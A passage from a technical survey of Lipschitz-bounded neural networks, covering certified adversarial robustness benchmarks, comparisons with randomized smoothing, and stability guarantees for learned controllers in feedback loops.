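| Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% |
| SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% |
| Almost-orthogonal layer | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% |

The SLL did worse with more classes, coming fourth of seven on CIFAR-10, joint last on CIFAR-100 and sixth on Tiny-ImageNet. But the convex potential layer satisfies the same matrix inequality with a simpler diagonal matrix, and Prach and colleagues recommended it overall because it had high certified accuracy and needed little computing. The extra freedom in the SLL's diagonal matrix therefore brought no visible benefit under a fixed time budget. Prach and colleagues left the Sandwich layer out of the main comparison.

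Later papers compare the best published network of each type, regardless of its size or training. These results use no generated data. BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, uses orthogonal matrices that reverse some directions and leave the rest unchanged.

| Data | Network | Parameters | Clean | At 36/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
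| | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SLL | 236 million | 47.8% | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| | Sandwich | 26 million | 46.3% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3% | 40.2% | 20.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 1.1 billion | 32.1% | 23.2% | 12.0% |
| | Sandwich | 39 million | 33.4% | 24.7% | 13.4% |
| | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
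| | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |

The leading networks, BRONet and LipNeXt, keep their weight matrices orthogonal instead of using semidefinite constraints, so the product bound they certify with is 1. The two semidefinite designs, the SLL and the Sandwich network, are clearly behind in clean accuracy and in certified accuracy at the smallest radius. At radius 108/255, however, the SLL beats both orthogonal networks on CIFAR-10 and ties with LipNeXt on CIFAR-100, while the Sandwich network beats BRONet on Tiny-ImageNet with about half the parameters. The Sandwich network also beats the SLL there with less than a twenty-eighth of its parameters, which is consistent with its ability to offset a large stretch in one layer with a small one in the next.

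These comparisons mix the effect of the layer with those of the loss, the architecture and the size. Lai and colleagues separated them by putting seven types of layer into the same architecture, with the same loss and generated data. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the SLL reached 76.8%, their own layer 78.3%, and the worst of the seven, LOT, 76.4%. The networks still differed in depth because some layers needed too much memory, but the gap between the SLL and the best layer was 1.5 points instead of the 5.8 in the table. Most of the SLL's apparent disadvantage therefore comes from the training and architecture used with it. Experiments show that SLL weights become nearly orthogonal during training anyway, which Hu and colleagues offer as a possible reason why the layers perform so similarly.

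ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, is a harder test. The next table includes LiResNet, an earlier network trained with a penalty on an estimate of its product bound.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | none | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
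| LiResNet | 51 million | none | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | none | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Neither paper reports a semidefinite design on ImageNet. BRONet's improvement over LiResNet comes more from its new loss than from its orthogonal layers. Starting from LiResNet's certified accuracy of 35.3% at radius 36/255, the new loss added 1.3 points, a different pooling step added 0.5, and the orthogonal layers added another 0.5. Much of LipNeXt's performance comes from its size. On a 400-class subset at radius 1, making the network four times as wide raised its certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while increasing its depth from 32 layers to 128 added less than one point.

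Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii. Training for radius 1 reduced clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%, so a user has to decide before training how much clean accuracy to give up for a larger radius.

### Other defences

The main alternatives differ in what they prove and how much work they need for each new image.

| Defence | Guarantee | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
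| Adversarial training | None | One pass through the network |
| Formal verification | Certain | A solver run, which can take exponential time if exact |
| Randomized smoothing | Holds with a chosen high probability | Thousands of passes, sometimes 100,000 |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Certain | One pass through the network |

Adversarial training prepares a network only for the input changes that a search can find, and Brau and colleagues note that many such empirical defences later failed against better attacks. Improving it also takes a lot of computation. The strongest adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network they cite used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations in training, and it classified 74% of test images correctly under attack. The fitted trend in accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, which would take about 10³⁰ operations to reach.

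Formal verification checks whether any allowed change to the input alters an existing network's answer. It encodes this question as a system of constraints for a solver. Exact verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Relaxed versions are faster but may fail to certify an image that is safe. Verification also doesn't make the network more robust. For the ResNet above, even a perfect verifier would only confirm that the nearest adversarial example is very close.

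Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into a new one, which adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation s and the two most frequent answers have probabilities p and q, the certified radius is

(s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With s = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, this gives 0.64. Brau and colleagues show that it is really a Lipschitz certificate. Averaging over noise gives each score Φ⁻¹(p) the Lipschitz bound 1/s, however erratic the original classifier is, so the gap between two scores has the bound 2/s.

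The program can't compute p and q exactly, so it estimates them from samples. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong, usually below 0.1%. Hu and colleagues consider even this too high for security-critical uses, and point out that reducing it takes more samples. Most studies of smoothing test no more than 1,000 images because of the computing time.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on a task that assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. One change to the image can affect many pixels, but a Lipschitz bound on the whole output limits the total effect. If the change has length at most ε, flipping the predicted class of pixel i uses at least rᵢ² of a budget of ε², where rᵢ is the pixel's certified radius. In the worst case, an attacker flips the pixels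 with the smallest certified radii first until the budget runs out. If every pixel has radius 0.02, a change of length 0.1 can flip at most 25 of them, because 25 × 0.02² = 0.1². A certificate that treated each pixel separately would have to allow for all of them flipping.

On street scenes of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, they measured the share of pixels that were certifiably correct.

| Radius | Method | Passes | Time per image | Certified pixels |
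|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 0.1 s | 81.8% |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 60 | 59.8 s | 53.5% |
| 0.1 | Smoothing | 80 | 62.1 s | 83.1% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | 0.1 s | 77.3% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing | 120 | 63.3 s | 84.8% |

Smoothing certified more pixels once it had enough samples, but took about 600 times as long. Part of its advantage comes from starting with a better, unconstrained network. When Massena and colleagues applied smoothing to the Lipschitz-bounded network itself, on photographs of pets, smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to beat the Lipschitz certificate. A minute per image is too slow for a camera in a moving car, so the Lipschitz bound is the practical choice there. Smoothing may well be better when someone can analyse an image overnight.

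### Small radii, other distances and wrong answers

The certified radii are small compared with the changes that people worry about. A change of 8 levels in every value of a CIFAR image is hard to see, yet it has a length of 1.74, four times the largest CIFAR radius in the tables. Even at small radii, the guarantees can be weak. Massena and colleagues certified a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel, and for changes of length 0.1 they could guarantee only that it would miss no more than 61% of polyp pixels. LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 on ImageNet from 14.2% to 22.4%, but on a 224 × 224 image that radius amounts to less than one level per value.

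A Euclidean radius also guarantees little about rotating an image or changing its lighting, since either can move the image a long way in Euclidean distance without changing what it shows. Guarantees can be converted between norms. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that converting the Euclidean guarantees of smoothing gives state-of-the-art results for changes measured by their largest entry. The conversion shrinks the radius, though, since a Euclidean radius r covers changes of only r/√n in each of n values. Other kinds of input need their own distance. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier with a Lipschitz bound in terms of edit distance, so its radius is a number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

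A certified answer may still be wrong. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, but computing it requires the true labels, which aren't available when the network is deployed. LipNeXt misclassifies 43% of ImageNet test images even without an attack, and certificates can't be used to identify them. The proof also assumes that the program computes L and the margin correctly, and some certifying programs have computed them incorrectly.

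### Attention

The certificate doesn't apply directly to transformers because standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz bound. An attention layer replaces each vector in a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so when tokens are far apart, a small change in one can move the average a long way.

Three tokens with one number each are enough to show this. Let them be t, R and −R, and set all the layer's weights to 1. The new value of the first token is

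(t·exp(t²) + R·exp(tR) − R·exp(−tR)) / (exp(t²) + exp(tR) + exp(−tR)).

At t = 0 its slope is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so no single bound on the slope holds for every R.

For inputs of limited size, such as images, Luo and colleagues list several finite bounds. One of them, by Valérie Castin and colleagues, grows roughly with the square of the input's size and the square root of the number of tokens. For 196 tokens of length at most 1, with the layer's weight matrices scaled to norm 1, this bound is about 54 for a single layer. Multiplying the bounds of a dozen such layers would give a network bound far too large for a useful certificate.

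Designers can instead change the attention layer. One version replaces the products with negative squared distances, which gives a finite bound, though it worsens as sequences get longer. Another, LipsFormer, uses the cosine of the angle between tokens and also replaces the normalisation layers, whose sensitivity is also unbounded. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt borrows ideas from transformer design but replaces attention with its fixed shifts, which preserve vector lengths exactly. Randomized smoothing can certify an unmodified transformer because it uses only the network's outputs, but it still takes thousands of passes per image.

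## Learned components inside feedback loops

A network that steers a drone or sets a valve affects its own later inputs, unlike an image classifier. Its output changes the physical system, and sensors feed the changed state back to the network. Errors can build up in this loop, so a network that closely imitates a good controller may still fail.

The plant (the system being controlled) x⁺ = 2x + u doubles its state x at each step unless the control input u counteracts it. The controller u = −1.05x works because it gives x⁺ = 0.95x, so the state shrinks at each step. A network fitted to this controller might return −0.95x instead. Its error is at most 0.1 for every state between −1 and 1, but it gives x⁺ = 1.05x, so the state grows. After 50 steps the state is more than 11 times its initial size and may be far outside the region where anyone tested the fit.

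Delay can have the same effect. In the plant x⁺ = x + u, the controller u = −1.5x halves the state and flips its sign at each step. If the measurement arrives one step late, the same controller produces ever larger swings. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that negative feedback is not the same as stability. The gentler controller u = −0.5x tolerates the delay, which is one reason to bound a controller's sensitivity.

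### Incremental gain and the small-gain condition

A plant has memory, so a change in its input affects its output for many steps, and a bound on its sensitivity has to compare whole sequences. Start the plant twice from the same state, with the input sequences u and u′, and call the outputs y and y′. The plant has incremental gain g if, for any two input sequences and any number of steps,

√(Σ‖y − y′‖²) ≤ g √(Σ‖u − u′‖²),

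where both sums run over all the steps so far. If the two runs start from different states, the right side gets an extra constant that depends on those states. For a network without memory, any Lipschitz bound is also an incremental gain, because the inequality holds at each step separately.

The plant x⁺ = 0.75x + u, with the state as its output, has incremental gain 4. A lasting change of 1 in its input eventually changes its output by 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

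Now let a network φ with Lipschitz bound L control a plant with gain g, so that u = φ(y) + d, where d is an outside disturbance. Write Δ for the difference between two runs from the same state, and ‖·‖ for the length of a whole sequence, as in the sums above. Then

‖Δy‖ ≤ g‖Δu‖ ≤ g(L‖Δy‖ + ‖Δd‖).

If gL is below 1, solving for ‖Δy‖ gives

‖Δy‖ ≤ g/(1 − gL) × ‖Δd‖.

The small-gain condition is gL < 1, where g is the plant's incremental gain and L is the network's Lipschitz bound. If g = 4, the condition holds for any network with L below 0.25, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the analysis as long as L stays below that limit. The loop may still be more sensitive than the plant alone, with a gain of up to 20 when L = 0.2.

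The same calculation applies to two runs that start from different states and receive the same disturbances. The sum of their squared output differences stays finite however long they run, so the outputs approach each other.

### Analysing plant and network together

The small-gain condition depends only on the size of the network's response, not its direction. In the plant with gain 4, the controller u = 0.25x cancels the decay and leaves x⁺ = x, so no higher limit on L would be safe for all networks. The controller u = −1.5x has a larger gain, but it gives x⁺ = −0.75x, which converges. Any network whose slopes stay within a closed interval inside (−1.75, 0.25) makes this loop a contraction, while the small-gain condition covers only slopes between −0.25 and 0.25.

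A joint matrix inequality for the plant and the network can use the direction. Suppose the controller is a single ReLU neuron, so the loop is x⁺ = 0.75x − σ(1.5x + b). Let d be the difference between two states and h the difference between the neuron's outputs. The slope restriction says that h(1.5d − h) ≥ 0. Adding 1.4 times this product to the change in squared distance gives

(0.75d − h)² − d² + 1.4h(1.5d − h) = −0.4375d² + 0.6dh − 0.4h².

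The right side is negative unless d and h are both zero, so the distance between any two runs shrinks. The network's Lipschitz bound is 1.5, six times the small-gain limit.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to deep networks. Its full inequality combines LipSDP's slope restrictions with the plant's equations, a weighted norm for the plant's state and a description of uncertain components such as imprecise actuators. The inequality grows with the number of neurons, as LipSDP's matrix does, and solving it for large networks runs out of memory. The paper therefore splits it into one inequality for the plant and one for the network, linked by shared matrices. The small-gain condition is the special case in which those matrices encode only the network's Lipschitz bound. The scalable method lets them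 encode more than this bound and improves them in alternating steps.

The table gives the lowest gain that each approach certified, from the disturbance to the loop's output. Lower is better.

| Plant | Network | Full inequality | Scalable method | Small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 60 layers of 50 neurons | 6.41 | 6.46 | 7.14 |
| Five states | 60 layers of 50 neurons | 7.68 | 7.75 | 9.20 |
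| Five states | 5,000 layers of 50 neurons | out of memory | 7.72 | 10.29 |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 neurons, 2 outputs | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.79 |

The docking result allows each thruster's force to be off by up to 5%. The network only adds a correction to a conventional linear controller, so the result isn't evidence that a network can dock a spacecraft on its own.

These certificates also don't prove that the loop settles at a single point. In the system x⁺ = 0.5x + (−1)ᵗ, where t counts the steps, all runs approach each other but end up alternating between 2/3 and −2/3. Wang and colleagues prove that a time-varying uncertain component can cause this kind of behaviour even when their inequality holds. If one run does settle, all the others settle at the same point.

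### When a controller is too gentle

The small-gain condition doesn't apply to an unstable plant, because the plant has no finite incremental gain. Stabilizing it may require a controller with a high Lipschitz constant. In the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, if the network has Lipschitz bound L, the difference between two states after one step is at least 1.2 − L times its previous size, so it can't shrink unless L exceeds 0.2. If the network always outputs zero, the state grows by 20% per step.

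If the actuator limits u to a magnitude of at most 1, no controller can bring this plant back from a state above 5, because without control the state grows by more than 1 per step there.

Experiments with reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to collect rewards, show that a Lipschitz bound can help but that too tight a bound does harm. Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, trained networks to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Without disturbances, a Sandwich network with a bound of 4 did almost as well as an unconstrained one, with a final reward of −157 against −153. The unconstrained network switched abruptly between turning the pendulum one way and the other. It could not hold the pendulum up with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and it also failed under an attack that altered its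 measurements by at most 0.11. The bounded network succeeded in both cases, with only small oscillations under attack.

A Lipschitz bound of 3 made the controller worse. Barbara and colleagues expected this, since the best controller for the task changes its output abruptly, and a network with a very low bound can't approximate it well.

A similar pattern appeared in the video game Pong, where the network saw the screen and moved a paddle. Unconstrained networks lost after tiny changes to the image. A Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 10 lost only when there was enough random noise to make the game difficult for a person. At a bound of 5, performance fell even without noise, although these networks may not have finished training. Networks that instead used almost-orthogonal layers or spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, never learned to win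 at bounds of 20 or less.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Controllers often need memory. A single position measurement doesn't reveal a velocity, for example, but a sequence of them does. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, combined a linear system that has memory with an implicit layer:

x⁺ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u + b₁

w = σ(C₁x + D₁₁w + D₁₂u + b₂)

y = C₂x + D₂₁w + D₂₂u + b₃.

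Here x is the memory, u the input, y the output and w the vector of neuron outputs. If D₁₁ is zero, the neurons form one ordinary hidden layer. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so computing w doesn't require solving an equation. The model includes all stable linear systems and all feed-forward networks.

It is a contraction if some positive definite P and positive diagonal Λ satisfy

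```
|  P      −C₁'Λ               |     | A'  |
| −ΛC₁    2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁'Λ   |  −  | B₁' | P | A  B₁ |   ≻ 0
```

The proof again compares two runs with the same input. Let v be the vector that enters the activation function. Evaluating the matrix's quadratic form at (Δx, Δw) gives

Δx'PΔx − Δx⁺'PΔx⁺ > 2Δw'Λ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0

whenever the two states differ. The last step is again the sum of slope restrictions, weighted by Λ. So the distance between the runs, in the norm given by P, shrinks at every step. The lower right block of the matrix is the condition from Lipschitz-bounded equilibrium networks. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the contraction constraint therefore also guarantees a unique solution w.

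A larger inequality of the same kind guarantees contraction and an incremental gain γ together. It ensures that

Δx'PΔx − Δx⁺'PΔx⁺ + γ‖Δu‖² − ‖Δy‖²/γ ≥ 2Δw'Λ(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

Summing over time cancels all the terms in P except the first and the last. If two runs start from the same state, the first term is zero. The last is nonnegative, so we can drop it, which leaves Σ‖Δy‖² ≤ γ²Σ‖Δu‖².

Revay and colleagues also found a free parameterization. After a change of variables, the contraction condition requires a matrix H to be positive definite. They set H = X'X + εI for a free matrix X and a small positive ε, then recover the model's weights from its blocks. In the simplest case, x⁺ = ax without neurons, H is a 2 × 2 matrix with diagonal entries p and q and off-diagonal entry r, and a = 2r/(p + q). Because H is positive definite, |r| < √(pq) ≤ (p + q)/2, so a lies between −1 and 1 for every X.

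The model was tested on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter jet. A device mounted on the wing shook the aircraft, and the network had to predict the vibrations that sensors recorded elsewhere on it. The models had about 118,000 parameters and were trained on four recordings of 73,728 samples each. The table shows results on three other recordings for the version that doesn't require solving an equation.

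| Imposed gain bound | Largest sensitivity found | Relative test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None, contraction only | 91.0 | 16.2% |

A tight Lipschitz bound nearly doubled the error, since an aircraft's structure can respond strongly to shaking at certain frequencies. Requiring only contraction barely increased the error. The contracting model was slightly more accurate than an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, and recurrent equilibrium networks typically had about a tenth of the sensitivity of an ordinary recurrent network. An earlier contracting model with D₁₁ = 0, meaning no connections among the neurons, had an error of 24%, compared with 16.8% for the contraction-only model whose connections could form loops. The connections reduced the error, but allowing them to form loops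 did not reduce it further.

The guarantee in this experiment covers the model, not the aircraft. Contraction keeps the simulated vibrations from diverging on new inputs, but the predictions can still be wrong. The University of Stuttgart's *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* reports that models with high accuracy on familiar data often fail on unfamiliar input sequences. Requiring dissipativity, an energy-related property that most physical systems have, improved the predictions on those sequences.

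### Controllers that respond to prediction errors

Engineers can avoid the small-gain limit if they have an exact linear model of the plant. They start with a conventional linear controller that stabilises the plant, run the model alongside the plant, and give the network only the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. The network's output enters both the plant and the model, so its effect cancels in this difference and doesn't feed back to the network. The loop therefore stays stable with any contracting network, however large its gain. The linear version of this construction is the Youla parameterization, and *React to Surprises* (2025) uses the name Youla-REN for the version with a recurrent equilibrium network.

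Revay and colleagues tested a contracting network in a controller for a simulated linear plant, with sudden disturbances of up to 10 and a control input limited to between −5 and 5. They drew a network with 50 states and 500 neurons at random and trained only its output layer, which made the training problem convex. The network responded strongly to small disturbances, quickly driving the output to zero, but limited its response to large ones. A linear controller has to respond in proportion to the disturbance, so staying within the input limits for large disturbances made it respond weakly to small ones and leave an error.

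If the model is inexact, the cancellation is incomplete and part of the network's output returns to its input. The small-gain condition then applies to this smaller loop. If the return path has incremental gain 0.1, the condition requires the network's incremental gain to be below 10. Contraction alone is no longer enough, because it guarantees a finite gain but not a specific bound.

### Controlling from an estimate of the state

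Many controllers need the full state of the plant, but sensors measure only part of it. An observer is a program that estimates the rest. Revay and colleagues trained a recurrent equilibrium network as an observer for a simulated chemical reaction along a line, with 51 points to estimate and a sensor only at the middle. The reaction wasn't contracting, so a simulation started from the wrong state stayed wrong. The observer received the sensor's measurements, and its estimates soon matched the true state.

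All runs of the observer approach the true state if the observer is a contraction for any given inputs and measurements and the true state is one of its possible runs. The free parameterization guarantees the first condition exactly, but training meets the second only approximately. As with the learned iterations earlier, a one-step error ε can grow to about ε/(1 − ρ) in the estimate.

Feeding the estimate to a controller creates a new loop, which may be unstable even if the controller and the observer each work well on their own. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* proves that it is stable in continuous time under four conditions:

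- With the true state as its input, the controller makes the plant contract, at a rate c.
- The controller has a Lipschitz bound K, and the plant's rate of change has a Lipschitz bound M with respect to the control input.
- The observer matches the plant exactly when its estimate is correct.
- The observer contracts at a rate r, whatever inputs and measurements it receives.

The true state and the estimate are then two runs of the same contracting observer, so the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as e⁻ʳᵗ. The controller's mistakes shrink with it. If e₀ is the initial estimation error and s₀ the plant's initial distance from its equilibrium, the distance at time t is at most

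s₀e⁻ᶜᵗ + MKe₀(e⁻ʳᵗ − e⁻ᶜᵗ)/(c − r)

when c and r differ. (For simplicity, all lengths here are in one norm.) The theorem covers unstable plants, which the usual results on connecting contracting systems exclude.

For example, the controller u = −3x makes the unstable plant dx/dt = x + u contract at rate 2. Suppose the observer contracts at rate 4 and its first estimate is off by 1. Even if the plant starts at its equilibrium, the bound allows it to move up to 0.375 away before it returns. This excursion is proportional to K, so a lower Lipschitz bound on the controller reduces it. But K can't go below 1 here, or the plant would no longer contract.

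Matching the plant exactly is the hardest condition for a learned observer to meet. The paper extends the theorem to an observer designed with the wrong value of a plant parameter and gives explicit bounds on the resulting error.

### Lyapunov functions and predictive controllers

Contraction compares pairs of runs, but a controller often has only one target. A proof can then use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system runs. For example, take the plant dx/dt = x + u + d with target x = 0, control u = −3x, and a disturbance d of at most 0.2 in magnitude. The rate of change of V = x² is at most −4x² + 0.4|x|. V therefore decreases whenever |x| is above 0.1, so the state ends up within 0.1 of the target.

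Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train one network as the control Lyapunov function V and another as the controller. Training checks only at sampled states that V decreases, so a separate program has to verify the decrease everywhere else. The program divides the state space into boxes, bounds V's rate of change over each box, and splits any box where the bound is inconclusive. The structure of the Lipschitz layers yields bounds on V's second and third derivatives, which let the program check larger boxes.

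On a bounded region, limiting the Lipschitz constant of V rules out no useful choice of V, since V keeps all its required properties when multiplied by a small positive number. The controller can't be rescaled this way, and Wei and colleagues suggest a larger bound for it. They tested the method on six simulated systems, including a cart that balances a pole and a planar quadrotor. The proof requires a known model of the plant and a known limit on the disturbance. It guarantees that the state reaches and stays in a region around the target, but not that it reaches the target itself.

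Another approach starts from a controller that already has a proof. At every step, model predictive control plans a sequence of inputs by solving an optimisation problem and applies the first one. This can be too slow for small devices, so engineers train a network to imitate the controller. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, treat the network's error as a disturbance. They choose an error limit ε, design a predictive controller that tolerates errors of that size, and then train a network that provably stays within the limit.

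Lipschitz bounds make the last step possible. Suppose that every state lies within a distance r of some training example, that the network's error on the examples is at most e, and that the original controller and the network have the Lipschitz bounds L₁ and L₂. By the triangle inequality, the error at any state is at most

e + (L₁ + L₂)r.

The difficulty is the number of examples required. If L₁ + L₂ is 10 and the second term must stay below 0.1, r must be below 0.01. For a state with four variables, each between 0 and 1, a regular grid this fine has about 100 million points, and each one requires solving the optimisation problem. Alsmeier and colleagues demonstrate their method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables.

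The safety margins can also become large. If the plant can magnify differences between states by a factor of 1.2 per step, the margin for a prediction 20 steps ahead is 187 times the margin for one step. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a long horizon may therefore leave no permissible plan.

### Errors in the plant model

The proofs about complete loops all use information about the plant, such as its gain, its equations or a limit on its disturbances. A Lipschitz bound on the network can't replace this information. In the small-gain example, a network with a bound of 0.2 is safe if the plant's gain is 4. If the gain is actually 6, the network still satisfies its bound, but the guarantee no longer holds because 6 × 0.2 is above 1.

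When the plant's equations are unknown, a network can learn them from data. In *Neural network based control of unknown nonlinear systems via contraction analysis*, Yin, De Persis and colleagues (2025) design a controller that makes the learned model contract, then examine its effect on the real plant. If the model contracts at rate c and the error in its predicted rate of change is at most ε in the same norm, the real state ends up within ε/c of the model's equilibrium. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that distance is 0.2. The error must stay within ε throughout the region the plant visits, but a test set measures it only at particular points. Delays and effects missing from the model make verification harder still, and Zenati and Aouf (2026) call verification under these conditions a fundamental challenge in *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*.

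*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the prior knowledge that the main learning methods need and the closed-loop guarantees they provide. Model-free reinforcement learning needs no knowledge of the plant's equations, and the paper lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic". The pendulum and Pong controllers are model-free. They have proven Lipschitz bounds on how far a disturbed measurement can change the next action, but only experimental evidence that they keep the pendulum upright or win the game.

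## What the constraint costs in tightness, computing time and expressive power

A Lipschitz constraint can exclude a useful network for two reasons. The network's true Lipschitz constant may exceed the limit, as with the abrupt controller that works best for the pendulum. Or the true constant may be within the limit while the certified bound exceeds it, so the constraint excludes a safe network unnecessarily. A tighter bound excludes fewer safe networks but usually takes longer to compute.

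### What the matrix inequality leaves out

LipSDP's inequality contains only the weights and an interval of possible slopes for each neuron, so its bound has to hold for every choice of biases. Simon Kuang, Yuezhu Xu and colleagues prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that this can make the bound very loose.

Suppose a ReLU network has one input and 100 hidden neurons, with input weights all equal to 1 and output weights alternating between 1 and −1. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs, so the output and the Lipschitz constant are both zero. If instead the neurons with output weight 1 have bias 1 and the others have bias −1, only the first group is active for inputs between −1 and 1, and the output has slope 50 there. LipSDP can't distinguish these two networks, which differ only in their biases, and returns 50 for both, while the product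 bound is 100.

Adding one more neuron, σ(x), to the first network gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1. With other biases, the same weights would give a slope of 51, so LipSDP's bound is at least 51 times too high. This factor grows in proportion to the layer's width and multiplies with depth. Three such blocks in a row still compute σ(x), but LipSDP can't certify a bound below 51³, or about 130,000. Kuang and colleagues give a similar construction for tanh.

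Dead neurons, which stay off for every input, cause the same problem. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then z is always zero because y is never negative. The product bound is a million. LipSDP's bound is also a million, because it must hold for any biases, and a bias of 1 in the second neuron would make that neuron active for some inputs. The inequality also doesn't account for which slopes occur together, so LipSDP returns 2 for σ(2x) − σ(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

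These networks are constructed to make the bound fail, and the bound can be much tighter for networks trained under the constraint. The Sandwich networks that fitted a square wave reached 99.9% of their Lipschitz cap, so the bound was almost tight.

### Recovering some of the loss

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) computes the exact Lipschitz constant of networks with piecewise linear activation functions. The problem is NP-hard, so this is practical only for small models.

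Another option, which takes less computation, is to use more facts about ReLU. Many functions have slopes between 0 and 1, but ReLU's output is also never negative, never below its input, and always equal to either zero or its input. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives all the quadratic inequalities that hold for a layer of ReLUs. Only ReLU and its mirror image, min(v, 0), satisfy all of them. A similar set for the differences between two runs can potentially give lower Lipschitz bounds than LipSDP.

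These inequalities involve copositive matrices. A matrix M is copositive if x'Mx ≥ 0 for every x without negative entries, which is hard to check exactly. In their stability analysis of recurrent networks, Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore replace copositivity with a stricter condition that a semidefinite program can check.

Felix Biertümpfel, Bin Hu and Peter Seiler proposed a two-copy method in October 2026. According to Kuang and colleagues, it uses a semidefinite program inside an exponential-time algorithm to reduce some of the losses described above. In general, a description of both runs of the network, instead of only their difference, can include the biases and the fact that two neurons switch on at the same input.

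Another way to recover information is to compute a local bound, as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) does for inputs in a ball around one point. Its algorithm bounds the input that each neuron can receive there and narrows the neuron's slope interval to match. A ReLU has slope 1 if it stays on throughout the ball and slope 0 if it stays off.

Suppose all the biases in the 100-neuron network are 1. In a ball of radius 1 around x = 3, every neuron is on, so the slopes cancel and the local bound is 0. If the ball contains x = −1, where the neurons switch, each slope can again be anything from 0 to 1, and the bound returns to 50 because separate intervals can't express that the neurons switch together.

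In Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments, the bounds for very small balls approached the norm of the network's derivative at the centre, and no valid local bound can be lower than that. Kuang and colleagues object that such methods become uninformative on large regions. These methods are better suited to certifying robustness around a single image than to certifying a controller that has to work throughout its operating range.

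### One large program or many small ones

Standard solvers for LipSDP use interior-point methods, which at each step solve a system of linear equations with one unknown per multiplier. For 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, its coefficients generally take up about 20 gigabytes. Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE* (2024), estimate that the computation grows as n⁴m⁴ for n hidden layers of m neurons, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 16.

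ECLipsE reduces this to nm⁴ by handling one layer at a time. Let g be the difference between two runs at one layer and h the difference at the next, and let W be the weights between them. Suppose that g'Mg measures squared length at the first of these layers. For any positive diagonal T, the slope restrictions give

2h'Th ≤ 2h'TWg ≤ g'Mg + h'TWM⁻¹W'Th,

where the second step completes a square. Rearranging gives

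h'M⁺h ≤ g'Mg, with M⁺ = 2T − TWM⁻¹W'T.

If M⁺ is positive definite, it defines a weighted norm for the next layer, and differences measured in these norms don't grow from one layer to the next. The calculation starts with M = I at the input. The final Lipschitz bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of WM⁻¹W', where W is now the output weight matrix and M is the matrix for the last hidden layer.

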